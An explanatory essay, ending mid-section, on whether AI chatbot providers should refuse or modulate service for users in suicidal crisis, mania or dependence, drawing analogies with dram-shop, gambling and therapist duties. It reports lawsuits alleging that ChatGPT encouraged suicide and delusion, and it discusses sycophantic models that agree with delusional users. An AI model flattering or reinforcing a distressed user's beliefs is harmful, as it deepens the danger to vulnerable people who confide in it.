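# Duties to refuse or modulate service for visibly vulnerable users of AI assistants

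## What a duty to refuse or modulate service would consist of

AI assistants, or chatbots, are programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude that reply to a user's messages in ordinary language. More than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week in early 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Nearly all of that use is unremarkable, but some people write to a chatbot while planning suicide, during a manic episode, or because they have mostly stopped talking to anyone else.

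In many American states, bartenders must stop serving customers who are visibly drunk, and dram-shop laws can make a bar liable for harm that follows from serving someone who is visibly drunk or under age. A similar duty for chatbot providers would have to specify what they must do when a user is visibly losing touch with reality or visibly planning suicide.

The question became pressing in 2025 and 2026 because families and users sued, alleging that ChatGPT had driven people to self-harm, delusion and in some cases suicide. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026) reports that one San Francisco judge was handling 33 coordinated lawsuits by December 2026. State legislatures acted at about the same time. In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) counted twelve states with laws on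 companion chatbots, which are chatbots designed or used to sustain a social or emotional relationship.

The comparison with a bar is useful but limited, because a chatbot may also be the only one a user confides in. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports on a 29-year-old woman who told a chatbot, but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend, about her suicidal thoughts. A chatbot can harm a user and also be the only place where that harm is visible. A rule that treats it only as a source of danger, like alcohol, will sometimes cut off the one conversation in which anyone could have offered help.

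### The five parts

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to particular people. The bartender's duty has five parts, and a chatbot provider's would have the same five:

1. The trigger, which is the condition that switches the duty on. In a bar this is visible intoxication.
2. The knowledge required. Actual knowledge means the bartender noticed that the customer was drunk. Constructive knowledge means the bartender should have noticed, and the law treats that as knowing.
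3. The act required. The bartender stops pouring.
4. The people protected: the drinker, or the pedestrian whom the drinker later runs over, or both.
5. The sanction, such as damages, a fine or the loss of a licence.

"A duty to vulnerable users" could describe very different laws. One law might require a provider to show a helpline number whenever a user states a plan to die, or else pay a modest fine. OpenAI and Anthropic already point such users to helplines, so they would have to change little. Another might require a provider to catch every delusion that a careful reader would have caught, suspend the account, and compensate anyone hurt if it fails to do so. To comply, the provider would need software that accurately scans every user's conversations for signs of mental illness.

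### The trigger: visible vulnerability

A visibly vulnerable user is one whose conversation shows signs of distress, delusion or dependence that a reasonable provider would notice. OpenAI separates these three rather different states in much the same way, and its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how common each one is.

The clearest case of visible vulnerability is acute crisis, in which the user is thinking about suicide or self-harm and often says so. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. At 900 million weekly users, that is about 1.35 million people.

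Delusion and mania are harder to see, partly because the user may feel happy. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes someone who has not slept for two nights, believes they are invincible, and cheerfully says they can drive around the clock. OpenAI conceded that ChatGPT might miss the danger or take the message as play, and could reinforce the belief by exploring it with curiosity. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 630,000 people by the same calculation.

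Dependence is the hardest sign to identify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes emotional dependence as involving intense need and craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, and habits of thought such as self-deception. OpenAI looks for exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, and it found possible signs of heightened attachment in another 0.15% of weekly users. In conversation, dependence looks undramatic. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which tests language models on simulated users in distress, includes instructions for playing a mildly dependent user, who mentions that a friend called and that they "didn't feel like picking up" because they would rather be talking to the assistant. Plenty of people who are fine have typed something similar on a bad evening. Usually no single message would justify stopping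 service, so dependence is a much weaker trigger than a stated plan to die.

The three states also overlap. *Lost in Delusion* classifies emotional dependence as a form of delusion, since its simulated user believes the relationship with the chatbot is real. OpenAI warns that its own categories overlap, so the percentages above shouldn't be added together. The states still need separate names because they develop at different speeds and, as argued below in the discussion of refusal, call for different responses.

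All three are states that a person passes in and out of. Age and medical diagnoses are fixed traits, and rules based on them apply whatever state the user is in. Anthropic, for example, requires users of Claude.ai to be 18 or over and disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors, even if they show no signs of distress. Legislators have written many rules of this sort. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that California's new laws include limits on chatbot sessions to protect children. New York followed in October with its own restrictions, covered in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Eichen and Leong (2026) find that state chatbot laws typically combine both approaches, setting controls on expressions of self-harm for all users and adding further protections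 for minors.

A diagnosis is a poor trigger for refusing or modulating service. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reports on a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking. A rule based on his diagnosis would have restricted him even when he was well. It would also do nothing for people without a diagnosis. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, had no history of mental health problems, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents his family in a suit over his death.

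The word "visible" limits the duty to what the conversation shows. A provider would not have to obtain medical records or guess at a user's mood from their purchases, and it would not be responsible for despair that a user kept hidden. This limit also protects users, because a duty to find out who is vulnerable by any available means would give providers a licence to snoop. The protection is only partial, because people tell chatbots far more than they tell bartenders, and judging from their messages whether they are vulnerable is itself intrusive. *AI Psychosis* (2026), a study of delusion-related language, cautions that scores inferring a person's mental state may amount to health-related data.

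### Knowledge: what a provider can notice

A bartender can see the customer, but usually no person is watching a chatbot's user, and the signs of vulnerability that the software can detect depend on how it works.

An assistant bases each reply on the current conversation and whatever the provider carries over from earlier ones. If nothing carries over, a user can describe a plan on Monday and ask an innocent-looking question about it in a new chat on Tuesday, when the assistant has no record of the plan. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced a partial remedy called safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier warning signs that the system keeps for a limited time and separately from ordinary memory. OpenAI built them for cases of suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not for slow-building delusion and dependence,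 where evidence from many separate chats would arguably help most.

Long conversations cause a different problem, and the users for whom a duty would matter most are often the ones having them. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might give a hotline number when a user first mentions suicide, then many messages later give an answer that breaks its own rules. In Anthropic's published tests, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages involving clear risk, but in only 86% of scenarios that ran over several turns. The longer scenarios also included more ambiguous material, so length may not explain the whole gap.

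Models can also be sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering the user against the evidence. Anthropic notes that sycophantic models tend to drop correct positions under pressure. This is a nuisance when a user wants praise for a mediocre poem, but it is more serious when a user has begun to believe that strangers are stealing their thoughts, because the model agrees where a friend would have looked worried. Unlike alcohol, which is no stronger when the drinker is already drunk, a sycophantic chatbot can become more harmful as its user becomes less well.

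Companies have found sycophancy hard to remove. When Anthropic had its newer models continue a broad set of older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic, the models changed course appropriately in between 10% and 37% of cases. The company had not selected those conversations for bad answers, so the figures are not failure rates for ordinary use, but it acknowledged that they left much room for improvement and attributed them to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. If sycophancy is a large part of the problem, a duty that applies only once a user shows signs of trouble starts late, and companies would have to take some of the precaution earlier, when they train the model.

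Finally, providers run classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a message or conversation is to belong to a category such as suicidal intent. Anthropic's classifier scans active conversations on Claude.ai and, when it flags one, displays a banner with sources of help. It also flags fiction about suicide, so a flag does not establish that the user is in danger. For possible violence, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a further step in which trained staff read the flagged material in context.

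This matters legally because it is unclear whether a flag counts as knowledge. Once an employee has read the conversation, the company has actual knowledge. If a classifier scored the conversation highly but no employee looked at it, lawyers can argue either way. A company that never ran a classifier knows nothing, which is the safest legal position under a rule requiring actual knowledge. A constructive knowledge rule removes that advantage, but someone must then decide what a reasonable provider would have caught. Connecticut's law comes close to this. According to Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations*, operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation, so failing to look can itself be a breach.

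### The act: from modulated service to refusal

Refusing service, the most severe response, means ending a conversation or suspending or closing an account. Modulating service means continuing it in a changed form. At the mild end, ChatGPT suggests a break during a very long session. A provider can also add a helpline banner, withhold one dangerous detail while continuing to talk, block a topic altogether, or move the conversation to a more cautious model, as OpenAI does with some sensitive conversations. It can also notify a parent or a contact whom the user chose in advance.

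A bartender's duty is mainly to refuse service, because a drunk customer is safer without another drink. Anthropic took the opposite approach to users at risk. In August 2025 it gave some Claude models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users, but directed them not to use it when a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else. Ending the chat would achieve little in any case, because the user could immediately open another.

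Others think that a chatbot should sometimes stop. According to Focal News, the Habib family alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when their son expressed suicidal thoughts. The disagreement seems smaller when users' states are considered separately. Refusal seems most defensible where the conversation itself is feeding the problem, as when a model and a manic user reinforce each other's escalation, and least defensible in an acute crisis, where it leaves a person alone. It is hard to know whether to refuse a dependent user, because they fear a sudden cut-off but endless availability sustains their dependence.

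A court also cannot simply ask what a good clinician would have wanted the model to write, because clinicians sometimes disagree. Psychiatrists and psychologists who rated model responses on these subjects for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

### The people protected, and the sanction

A first-party claim comes from the person served or their family, while a third-party claim comes from someone that person injured. The suit over Mathias Habib's death is a first-party claim. So are two suits that Tech Justice Law filed alongside it for Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who survived and allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis. A third-party claim might come from the victim of a user whose paranoia the chatbot had encouraged. The distinction affects how strong the case for a duty is, because a defendant can argue that the user made their own choices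 in response to a first-party claim, but not in response to a bystander's.

Psychotherapists have faced a duty to protect third parties for decades. Under a principle from the California case *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a therapist may have to protect a person whom a patient threatens. Lawfare has raised the question of how that principle applies when the warning of harm comes in a conversation with a chatbot. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others, but in August 2025 it said it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy.

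If the sanction is large damages after a death, a provider has reason to shut down any conversation that comes near the subject, including those doing some good. A safe harbour, which shields a provider from liability if it followed specified precautions, removes much of that fear, but also much of the reason to do more than the precautions require. State attorneys general have mostly sued over deceptive safety claims instead. Eight of them sued OpenAI on a single day in October 2026, and Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) describes the main charge as unfounded claims of safety. California's attorney general sued a month later, alleging deceptive safety claims and a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). A state can win on deception without a court deciding what a provider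 owes to an individual user in distress.

### Who disagrees

The families' lawyers say the harm comes from deliberate design, above all from building chatbots to foster emotional intimacy. OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgment until the facts come out in court, and argues in its filings that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from the stricter rules on defective products. Much of the debate in the legislatures is about which chatbots the rules should cover. McQue (2026) reported in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies were trying to word safety rules to exempt some of their key products. In California, a mental health provider sponsored a follow-up bill on companion chatbots, and a broadband trade association opposed it. According to a State Assembly committee, the association objected that the definition of "companion chatbot"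 was too broad and asked for New York's instead.

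## How alcohol-service laws work and what they have achieved

Dram-shop laws grew out of the temperance movement and take their name from shops that sold spirits by the dram, a small measure. According to *Social Host Liability*, an article in the Indiana Law Journal, Wisconsin passed the first in 1850, making innkeepers pay for injuries that resulted from their sales. Indiana passed its own in 1853 and repealed it five years later. Courts and legislatures have gone back and forth ever since, but 42 states and Washington, D.C., now have some version, according to the Texas Tribune's *When is a business to blame for over-serving?* (2025).

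### The elements of a claim

A person suing a bar usually has to prove a sale, visible intoxication, some degree of knowledge, causation and an injury.

The sale matters because most of these laws are aimed at businesses, and private hosts are often exempt. In *Ennabe v. Manosa* (2014), the Supreme Court of California held that a jury could treat the entrance fee at a house party as a sale of alcohol. The party was in an empty house, where a friend of the host stood at the gate and charged strangers $3 to $5 to come in. The drinks inside were free. One of the strangers, who was under 21 and visibly drunk, later ran over and killed another guest.

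Visible intoxication depends on how the customer looked when the server handed over the drink. A customer who was very drunk but hid it well was not visibly intoxicated, and neither was one who began to stagger an hour after leaving.

States differ on what a server must have known to be liable. Michigan uses constructive knowledge, which the State Bar of Michigan describes as whether an ordinary observer would have seen signs of intoxication, so a bartender can't avoid liability by failing to look. In 1987 the Texas Supreme Court ruled that bars could be liable if they knew or should have known that a customer was drunk, but the same week the legislature adopted a rule that is harder for claimants to meet. A claimant in Texas must now prove it was apparent to the provider that the customer was so obviously drunk as to be a clear danger.

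Courts used to reject these claims outright, reasoning that the customer's decision to drink, rather than the sale, caused the harm. Modern dram-shop laws drop that rule, but the claimant must still show that the intoxication was a proximate cause of the injury, meaning a cause close enough for the law to assign responsibility. Texas courts have held, for instance, that selling alcohol to a passenger cannot cause a crash unless the passenger interfered with the driving.

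When a drunk customer injures someone, a court may have to decide what share of the damages the seller owes. The Texas Supreme Court considered this question in *F.F.P. Operating Partners, L.P. v. Duenez* (2007). According to the court, Roberto Ruiz drank a case and a half of beer while cutting firewood, bought another twelve-pack at a convenience store, and then collided with the Duenez family. A trial court ordered the store's owner to pay $35 million, but the Supreme Court threw out that judgment because a jury should have divided the blame between the store and the driver.

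### From the last drink to the judgment

The Texas Supreme Court's *Raoger Corporation v. Barrie Myers*, decided in April 2025, shows how a strong-looking claim can fail. Nasar Khan and a companion arrived at Cadot, a restaurant in Dallas, at about 10 p.m. on 29 November 2018. Their tab, open from 10:23 to 10:30, listed three vodka drinks and a glass of sparkling wine. Khan said he had also paid cash for a beer. He drove his companion home, went in for a while, and set off again shortly before midnight. Minutes later he hit Barrie Myers's car from behind, causing it to roll several times. At 3:06 a.m. Khan's blood alcohol was 0.139, against a legal limit of 0.08. The bartender estimated that reaching that level would have taken eight drinks, and Myers's expert estimated ten to nineteen.

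Khan had been served alcohol and was over the limit when he drove, and the crash caused a serious injury. But the case depended on how intoxicated he had appeared at the restaurant. He said he had been walking and talking normally, and his companion and the restaurant's owner agreed. The bartender didn't remember him. Even the police officer at the crash suspected nothing until a sergeant thought he smelled alcohol.

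Myers's best evidence was Khan's concession that the server should have noticed he was drunk. The Texas Supreme Court gave it no weight because Khan had worked that out afterwards from the blood test, which can show how much someone drank but not how they looked. The court added that even undisputed proof of an outrageous number of drinks would not be enough on its own. The trial judge had ruled for the restaurant without a trial in 2021, and an appeals court had reversed that ruling in 2023. The Supreme Court reinstated it more than six years after the crash, so Myers lost his claim against the restaurant.

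The gap in Myers's case was that nobody had a record of what the server saw. A chatbot provider often has the whole transcript.

### Claims by the drinker

American dram-shop laws mainly protect third parties, such as Myers. Many states bar or limit the drinker's own claim on the ground that adults are responsible for their own drinking. Michigan and Connecticut, for example, give the intoxicated customer no claim under their dram-shop acts. The Habib, Hill and Works suits against OpenAI are first-party claims, so they resemble the dram-shop claims that many states bar or limit.

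Texas law is more generous to drinkers. In *20801, Inc. v. John L. Parker*, which the Texas Supreme Court decided in 2008, a man could sue a pool hall under the act even though he was the one who had been drinking. He said the pool hall had served him ten to fifteen free drinks on its opening night. He got into an argument with another man, the manager told him to leave, and the other man punched him in the car park. He said the punch left him with a brain injury.

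Canada's leading case, *Jordan House v. Menow*, also protected the drinker. Menow was a regular at a hotel bar in Ontario. Silberberg (1974), in *The Intoxicated Patron*, recounts that the staff knew he became reckless when drunk and had instructions not to serve him unless a responsible person was with him. One evening they served him anyway, continued after he was visibly drunk, and then turned him out into the dark and rain. The manager knew he would probably walk home along a main highway, and a car hit him there. The trial judge found the hotel, the driver and Menow equally at fault, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the hotel's liability. Kostal and Chamberlain (2023) describe Menow as an impoverished Indigenous man whose claim succeeded in every court without a clear precedent.

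The judges reached that result for different reasons. Justice Laskin stressed the relationship between a bar and its customer, and that the hotel had kept serving Menow when it knew he was drunk. A stranger who saw Menow staggering would have had no legal duty to help him. Laskin declined to make every tavern owner a "watch dog" for every customer who drinks too much. Justice Ritchie put more weight on what the staff knew about Menow himself.

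Canadian courts later extended the duty to other people on the road. In *Stewart v. Pettie et al* (1995), the Supreme Court of Canada also said that a business cannot escape liability by deliberately arranging its premises so that it can't tell when to intervene. A chatbot company that deliberately ran no classifier would be trying to avoid liability in much the same way.

Australia took the opposite approach. Shane Scott was drinking at a hotel in Tasmania when he heard a rumour that police were testing drivers nearby. He and a friend locked his wife's motorcycle in a storeroom with the help of the licensee, who understood that Scott's wife would collect him. The licensee later told Scott he had had enough to drink and offered to ring her. Scott swore at him, refused the offer and asked for the motorcycle. The licensee asked three times whether he was fit to ride, and each time Scott said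 yes. Scott died on the way home.

*C.A.L. No 14 Pty Ltd v Motor Accidents Insurance Board* (2009) concerned a licensee's liability for the death of Scott, a customer who rode his motorcycle after drinking. The High Court of Australia rejected the claim on three separate grounds. It was not satisfied that ringing Scott's wife would have saved him. It also held that the licensee had done enough by offering to ring her, and that he had owed Scott no duty to stop him riding. Such a duty would have overridden an adult's wishes and forced the licensee to break the law by keeping the motorcycle or detaining Scott.

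The joint judgment then went further than the facts required and rejected any general duty to monitor what customers drink or protect them from the consequences. The three judges thought such a duty would be hard to carry out, because some people show the effects of alcohol early and others late, and an observer can mistake high spirits for drunkenness. Questioning customers about how they feel would also intrude on their privacy. The judges objected on grounds of autonomy too, and thought it wrong for the law of negligence to encourage "an interfering paternalism" among publicans nervous about liability. Chief Justice French agreed with the result but gave no opinion on the general question.

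The High Court of Australia found the reasoning in *Jordan House* unconvincing, but differences in the facts help reconcile the two cases. The Canadian hotel knew Menow's history, kept serving him and put him out on the road, whereas the Australian licensee stopped serving Scott and tried to get him home. The Australian judges also left room for exceptional cases, such as a customer too drunk to make any rational judgment, and the trial judge would have added drinkers known to be mentally ill. Someone who tells a chatbot that they have not slept for days and cannot die seems closer to those exceptions than to Scott. The High Court did not decide whether third parties could sue, and publicans could still be fined for serving people who appeared drunk.

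### How California created a duty and abolished it

California matters most here because many of the chatbot suits are in its courts. Before 1971, its judges followed the old rule that the drinking, not the sale, caused the harm. Serving an obviously drunk customer had been a crime since 1953, but the victim could not sue the seller. In *Vesely v. Sager* (1971), the Supreme Court of California called the old rule "patently unsound" and let people injured by a drunk customer sue the seller.

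The duty then grew quickly. In 1976 the Supreme Court of California applied it to a Nevada casino whose customer drove into California and injured someone there. In *Coulter v. Superior Court* (1978), the court extended it to private hosts who served an obviously drunk guest knowing that the guest meant to drive. The same year, the court considered a claim brought for two small children whose father had died after a bartender, knowing he had turned 21 that day, served him a lot of strong liquor. It held that the trial judge was wrong to dismiss the claim.

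Within months, the legislature responded with a statute that expressly overturned *Vesely*, the casino case and *Coulter*, and restored the rule that drinking, not serving, is the proximate cause. It kept one exception, for licensed sellers who serve an obviously intoxicated minor. The Supreme Court of California upheld the scheme in 1981 but called it odd, because unlicensed sellers kept full immunity. The legislature closed that gap in 1986.

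Section 25602 of the California Business and Professions Code, last amended in 1978 and still in force, makes it a misdemeanour to serve an obviously intoxicated person but removes civil liability for doing so. An exception allows both the drinker and anyone the drinker injures to sue if the intoxicated customer was under 21. A separate provision, in force since 2011, allows claims against adults who knowingly serve alcohol at home to someone under 21.

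The Supreme Court has stated plainly that obviously intoxicated adults, and the people they injure, have no claim against the seller. However, *Laws and Liability*, a California Department of Alcoholic Beverage Control training page for alcohol sellers, warns that negligent or reckless sales might lead to common-law claims whatever the customer's age. The court's account is the safer guide because the page, by its own disclaimer, is not legal advice.

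These statutes apply only to alcohol, so they don't protect OpenAI. But they make it awkward for a plaintiff in San Francisco to compare the company to a bar, because a California bar that serves a visibly drunk adult commits a crime but isn't liable to the victim for damages.

### Caps, insurance and safe harbours

States that keep dram-shop liability often limit it. Connecticut caps damages at $250,000. Illinois set its caps in 1998 at $45,000 for injury to a person or property and $55,000 for a family's loss of support, and adjusts them for inflation. A cap makes the risk easier to insure, but it means that damages cover only a fraction of a badly injured victim's costs.

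A judgment against a bar is worth little if the bar cannot pay it, and the same would be true of small AI firms. Some states therefore make liability insurance a condition of the licence. Michigan requires cover of $50,000 and Oregon $300,000. South Carolina set its requirement at $1 million in 2017 for places that serve alcohol after 5 p.m., and owners complained that the premiums were putting them out of business. In 2025 the legislature let bars carry less cover if they took precautions such as training their staff. Insurance can improve behaviour in this way if insurers or legislators can tell careful bars from careless ones, since careful bars save nothing on insurance when every bar pays the same premium.

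Under a Texas safe harbour, an employer is not responsible for an employee serving someone obviously drunk if the employer requires staff to attend an approved course, the employee attended it, and the employer did not directly or indirectly encourage the violation. In the Parker case, the Texas Supreme Court said that it knew of no similar statute in any other state. It also held that the bar must prove that it required the training and that the employee attended, and the injured person must then prove encouragement.

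An owner can encourage staff to serve drunk customers without intending to. The court's examples were an owner who serves drunk customers himself, one who never punishes staff for doing so, and one who sets a very high sales quota regardless of how many customers there are. If a chatbot company rewarded its staff purely for the time users spent chatting, that might count as encouragement for the same reason as the sales quota.

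The protection is still strong. In the Texas Court of Appeals' *Watson v. Shooters Billiards & Sports Bar, LLC* (2025), a dead man's family sued a bar that had required the course and whose employee had taken it. The family therefore had to prove that the bar had encouraged the employee to break the law, and it lost. The Texas Civil Justice League's *Austin Court of Appeals Affirms Defense Summary Judgment in Dram Shop Case* explains the reasoning from a business perspective.

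The state's alcohol regulator, TABC, applies a stricter version of the safe harbour when it decides whether to penalise the licence holder. This version also requires written policies that every employee has read, certification within 30 days of hiring, and fewer than three such violations in twelve months. A bar that keeps serving drunk customers can therefore lose the regulator's protection even if its policies and certifications are in order. The civil safe harbour doesn't limit the number of violations, though a long record of them might help a claimant prove that the bar encouraged its staff to break the law.

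### Whether the laws reduce harm

The best-known review is by Rammohan and colleagues (2011), *Effects of Dram Shop Liability and Enhanced Overservice Law Enforcement Initiatives on Excessive Alcohol Consumption and Related Harms*. They carried it out for the Community Guide, an American programme that assesses public health measures. They found eleven studies of dram-shop liability. In the studies that measured alcohol-related traffic deaths, liability was associated with a median reduction of 6.4% in these deaths, with estimates ranging from 3.7% to 11.3%.

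An effect of that size would save many lives, and the studies agree on its direction. But most compare states or years with and without liability, and nobody assigned the laws at random. A state that makes bars liable may be cracking down on drunk drivers at the same time. Researchers can adjust for other laws they know about, but not for a general change in attitudes.

Wagenaar and Holder (1991), in *Effects of Alcoholic Beverage Server Liability on Traffic Crash Injuries*, studied Texas after two widely publicised lawsuits against servers in 1983 and 1984. They tracked single-vehicle crashes at night, which often involve alcohol, and found that those causing injury fell by 6.5% after the first suit and by a further 5.3% after the second. The timing makes a causal effect more plausible. It also suggests that bar owners were reacting to the news, since the state's Supreme Court did not recognise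 servers' legal duty until 1987.

A later study, *Effects of Dram Shop, Responsible Beverage Service Training, and State Alcohol Control Laws on Underage Drinking Driver Fatal Crash Ratios* (Scherer et al., 2015), found a smaller effect in a narrower group, underage drinking drivers. Dram-shop liability was associated with a 2.4% reduction in the study's measure of fatal crashes involving these drivers, and server training laws with a 3.6% reduction.

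Direct tests suggest that bartenders usually serve drunk customers. Researchers hire actors to stumble, slur and fumble with their money, and then order a drink. *Illegal Alcohol Sales to Obviously Intoxicated Patrons at Licensed Establishments* (Toomey et al., 2004) reported that the actors could buy alcohol 79% of the time. A later study, *Can Obviously Intoxicated Patrons Still Easily Buy Alcohol at On-Premise Establishments?* (Toomey et al., 2016), tested 340 bars and restaurants and found that 82% served the actors.

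The strength of these studies is that the researchers know the signs of intoxication were visible. The studies can't show what happens to real customers afterwards, and a server may treat a stranger ordering one drink differently from a regular on his ninth. Even so, a refusal rate of about one in five is hard to reconcile with the idea that liability works by making servers refuse. Liability may instead work earlier in the evening, through smaller measures, fewer cheap-drink promotions and more taxis, or the traffic studies may overstate its effect. The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right.

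Servers refuse more often when they expect someone to check. In Washtenaw County, Michigan, plainclothes police officers visited bars and cited those that served drunk customers. McKnight and Streff (1994), in *The Effect of Enforcement upon Service of Alcohol to Intoxicated Patrons of Bars and Restaurants*, found that refusals of actors posing as drunk customers rose from 17.5% to 54.3%, then fell to 41%. The share of arrested drunk drivers who had come from bars and restaurants fell from 31.7% to 23.3%. These results come from one county, and Rammohan and colleagues, who found only two studies of such enforcement, judged the evidence insufficient.

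Stockholm combined training with stricter enforcement and cooperation between bars and the authorities. *Overserving at Licensed Premises in Stockholm* (Wallin, Gripenberg and Andréasson, 2005) reports that refusals rose from 5% in 1996 to 70% in 2001. The increase is impressive, but the figures can't show how much of it came from the training.

Evaluations of server training alone have produced conflicting results. Oregon made training compulsory for servers in the 1980s, and *Mandated Server Training and Reduced Alcohol-Involved Traffic Crashes* (Holder and Wagenaar, 1994) estimated that single-vehicle night-time crashes were 23% lower after three years. The study covered only one state and had no random assignment. *Interventions in the Alcohol Server Setting for Preventing Injuries* (Ker and Chinnock, 2008), a Cochrane review of 23 studies, found no reliable evidence that such programmes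 prevent injuries. Ker and Chinnock noted that bars often failed to carry out the programmes, so compulsory ones might do better.

In *A Randomized Trial to Evaluate a Management Training Program to Prevent Illegal Alcohol Sales*, Toomey and colleagues (2008) trained the owners and managers of some bars but not others. Sales to actors playing drunk initially fell by 23% relative to the untrained bars, but the difference disappeared within three months. By comparison, a Texas server's training certificate is valid for two years.

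## Duties in gambling, pharmacy and psychotherapy, and how far the comparisons carry

An online bookmaker sees only account records, much as a chatbot provider sees only conversations, so gambling rules may be a better guide than dram-shop law to noticing remotely that a user is in trouble. Pharmacists and psychotherapists resemble chatbots in that much of what they provide is advice, and refusing to serve people may leave them worse off.

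### Gambling: monitoring and intervention

Online gambling companies in Great Britain must slow, stop or refuse service when customers show signs of harm. The Gambling Commission's *Remote customer interaction*, a licence condition, requires them to monitor customers from the moment an account opens. They must track the amount and pattern of each customer's spending, time spent gambling, risky behaviour such as chasing losses, use of tools such as deposit limits, account warning signs such as failed deposits, and anything relevant the customer tells them. A company that breaches the condition risks a fine, the loss of its licence or prosecution.

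A gambling company's response must match the number and strength of the signs of harm. The Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2022) gives examples, starting with a pop-up or email about gambling management tools, then a phone call from an employee. The company may then require the customer to set a spending limit, set one itself or, as a last resort, close the account. But a customer who gives cause for serious concern immediately after registering needs a strong response at once.

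When the signs are strong, the company must also stop marketing to that customer and block new bonus offers. A chatbot provider could similarly switch off notifications for a dependent user and drop the questions that assistants often ask at the end of a reply. This would be easy to do, and the user would lose nothing they had asked for.

Gambling companies have too many customers to watch by hand, so strong signs of harm must trigger automated action. An employee must then review how it worked in each customer's case, and the customer can contest the decision. Companies decide for themselves which signs count as strong, so they are tempted to set a definition that almost nobody meets. The Commission partly addresses this by making them check that the number of customers they contact is at least in line with the published rate of problem gambling. A chatbot regulator could use a base rate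 (the share of all users who have the condition) in the same way, but the ChatGPT figures quoted earlier come from OpenAI itself.

Under the rules, companies must act on what they already know about a customer, but they don't have to screen every customer for illness or bereavement. One of the Commission's examples of failure is a company that keeps offering bonuses to a customer who has mentioned a recent bereavement and trouble with gambling. Companies also need a procedure for escalating the risk if a customer talks about self-harm, including to the emergency services if necessary.

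Under a newer plan, set out in the Gambling Commission's *Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach* (2026), the largest operators will have to obtain credit-reference data on customers whose net deposits exceed £5,000 within 24 hours, or £2,500 for high-risk groups such as people under 25. For customers aged 25 and over, the thresholds will eventually fall to £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days. Fewer than 3% of accounts would then need a check.

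*Financial risk assessments update* (Rhodes, 2026) explains that the Commission limited the checks to high spenders because the data are sensitive. Chatbot providers could follow the same principle by letting staff read a conversation only after some less intrusive signal. The Commission has also promised not to punish companies in the early stages for failing to act on an assessment, so at first they will have to carry out the checks but will have little obligation to act on the results. In November, *Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups* (Tupikova, 2026) reported that the Commission would confirm the timetable for the first stage at the end of the year.

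### Whether intervention reduces gambling

NatCen's *Patterns of Play* (2022) analysed records from 139,152 accounts at seven British operators in 2018–19, before the current rules. About 10% of online gamblers may have been experiencing harm, but the operators contacted only 3.9% of account holders about it, usually by email, and phoned 0.13%. They contacted only a little over a third of even those customers who spent more than £2,000 in the year. The operators had a financial reason not to intervene, since the top 10% of customers by amount staked provided 79% of their revenue.

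The Gambling Commission's *Online operator customer interactions* reports 13.3 million interactions by the largest online gambling companies in 2024–25, but only 6% were direct. The Commission doesn't collect data on the quality or impact of these interactions, so the total can't show whether they helped anyone.

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in Norway, reported in *Reaching out to big losers leads to sustained reductions in gambling* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2020). Researchers took the top 0.5% of spenders at Norsk Tipping, the state gambling company, and matched them in groups of three. In each group, one customer was assigned a phone call about their spending, one a letter and one no contact. Over the following year, expected losses fell by 30% among those who took the call, 13% among those who got the letter and 7% among those left alone. These figures cover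 only groups in which customers received the assigned contact, which probably overstates the call's effect, but the call still reduced losses more than no contact when the researchers included everyone. More than 93% of the customers were still with the company a year later, so the call reduced gambling without driving customers away.

Later studies are weaker but point in the same direction. Landauer summarises an analysis of 4,752 Norsk Tipping customers whom staff tried to call between 2022 and 2024. Gambling fell by a small to medium amount among those who completed a call, and it fell least among customers over 30 with high losses and those with a long-standing high-risk rating. The study had no control group, and customers called when their gambling was at its worst might have cut down anyway. In Sweden, *Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling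 operator* (Hakansson, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) compared customers who answered with customers whom staff couldn't reach. Those who answered were more likely to set limits (10% against 5%) and to bar themselves (11% against 8%), but the groups did not clearly differ in how many stopped gambling altogether.

None of these studies could rule out that customers moved their gambling elsewhere. Norwegians have few legal alternatives to Norsk Tipping, and the Gambling Commission's *The impact of operator practices* says it is uncertain whether gamblers in Britain would behave like those in countries like Norway. A chatbot user can switch to a rival in a minute.

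A personal call is therefore the best-supported response, but companies have used it least. It would be hard to copy at ChatGPT's scale. Each week, roughly 1.35 million users have conversations that indicate possible suicidal planning or intent. Calling each of them for fifteen minutes would take about 8,400 full-time staff, assuming everyone answered.

### Why gamblers usually lose in court

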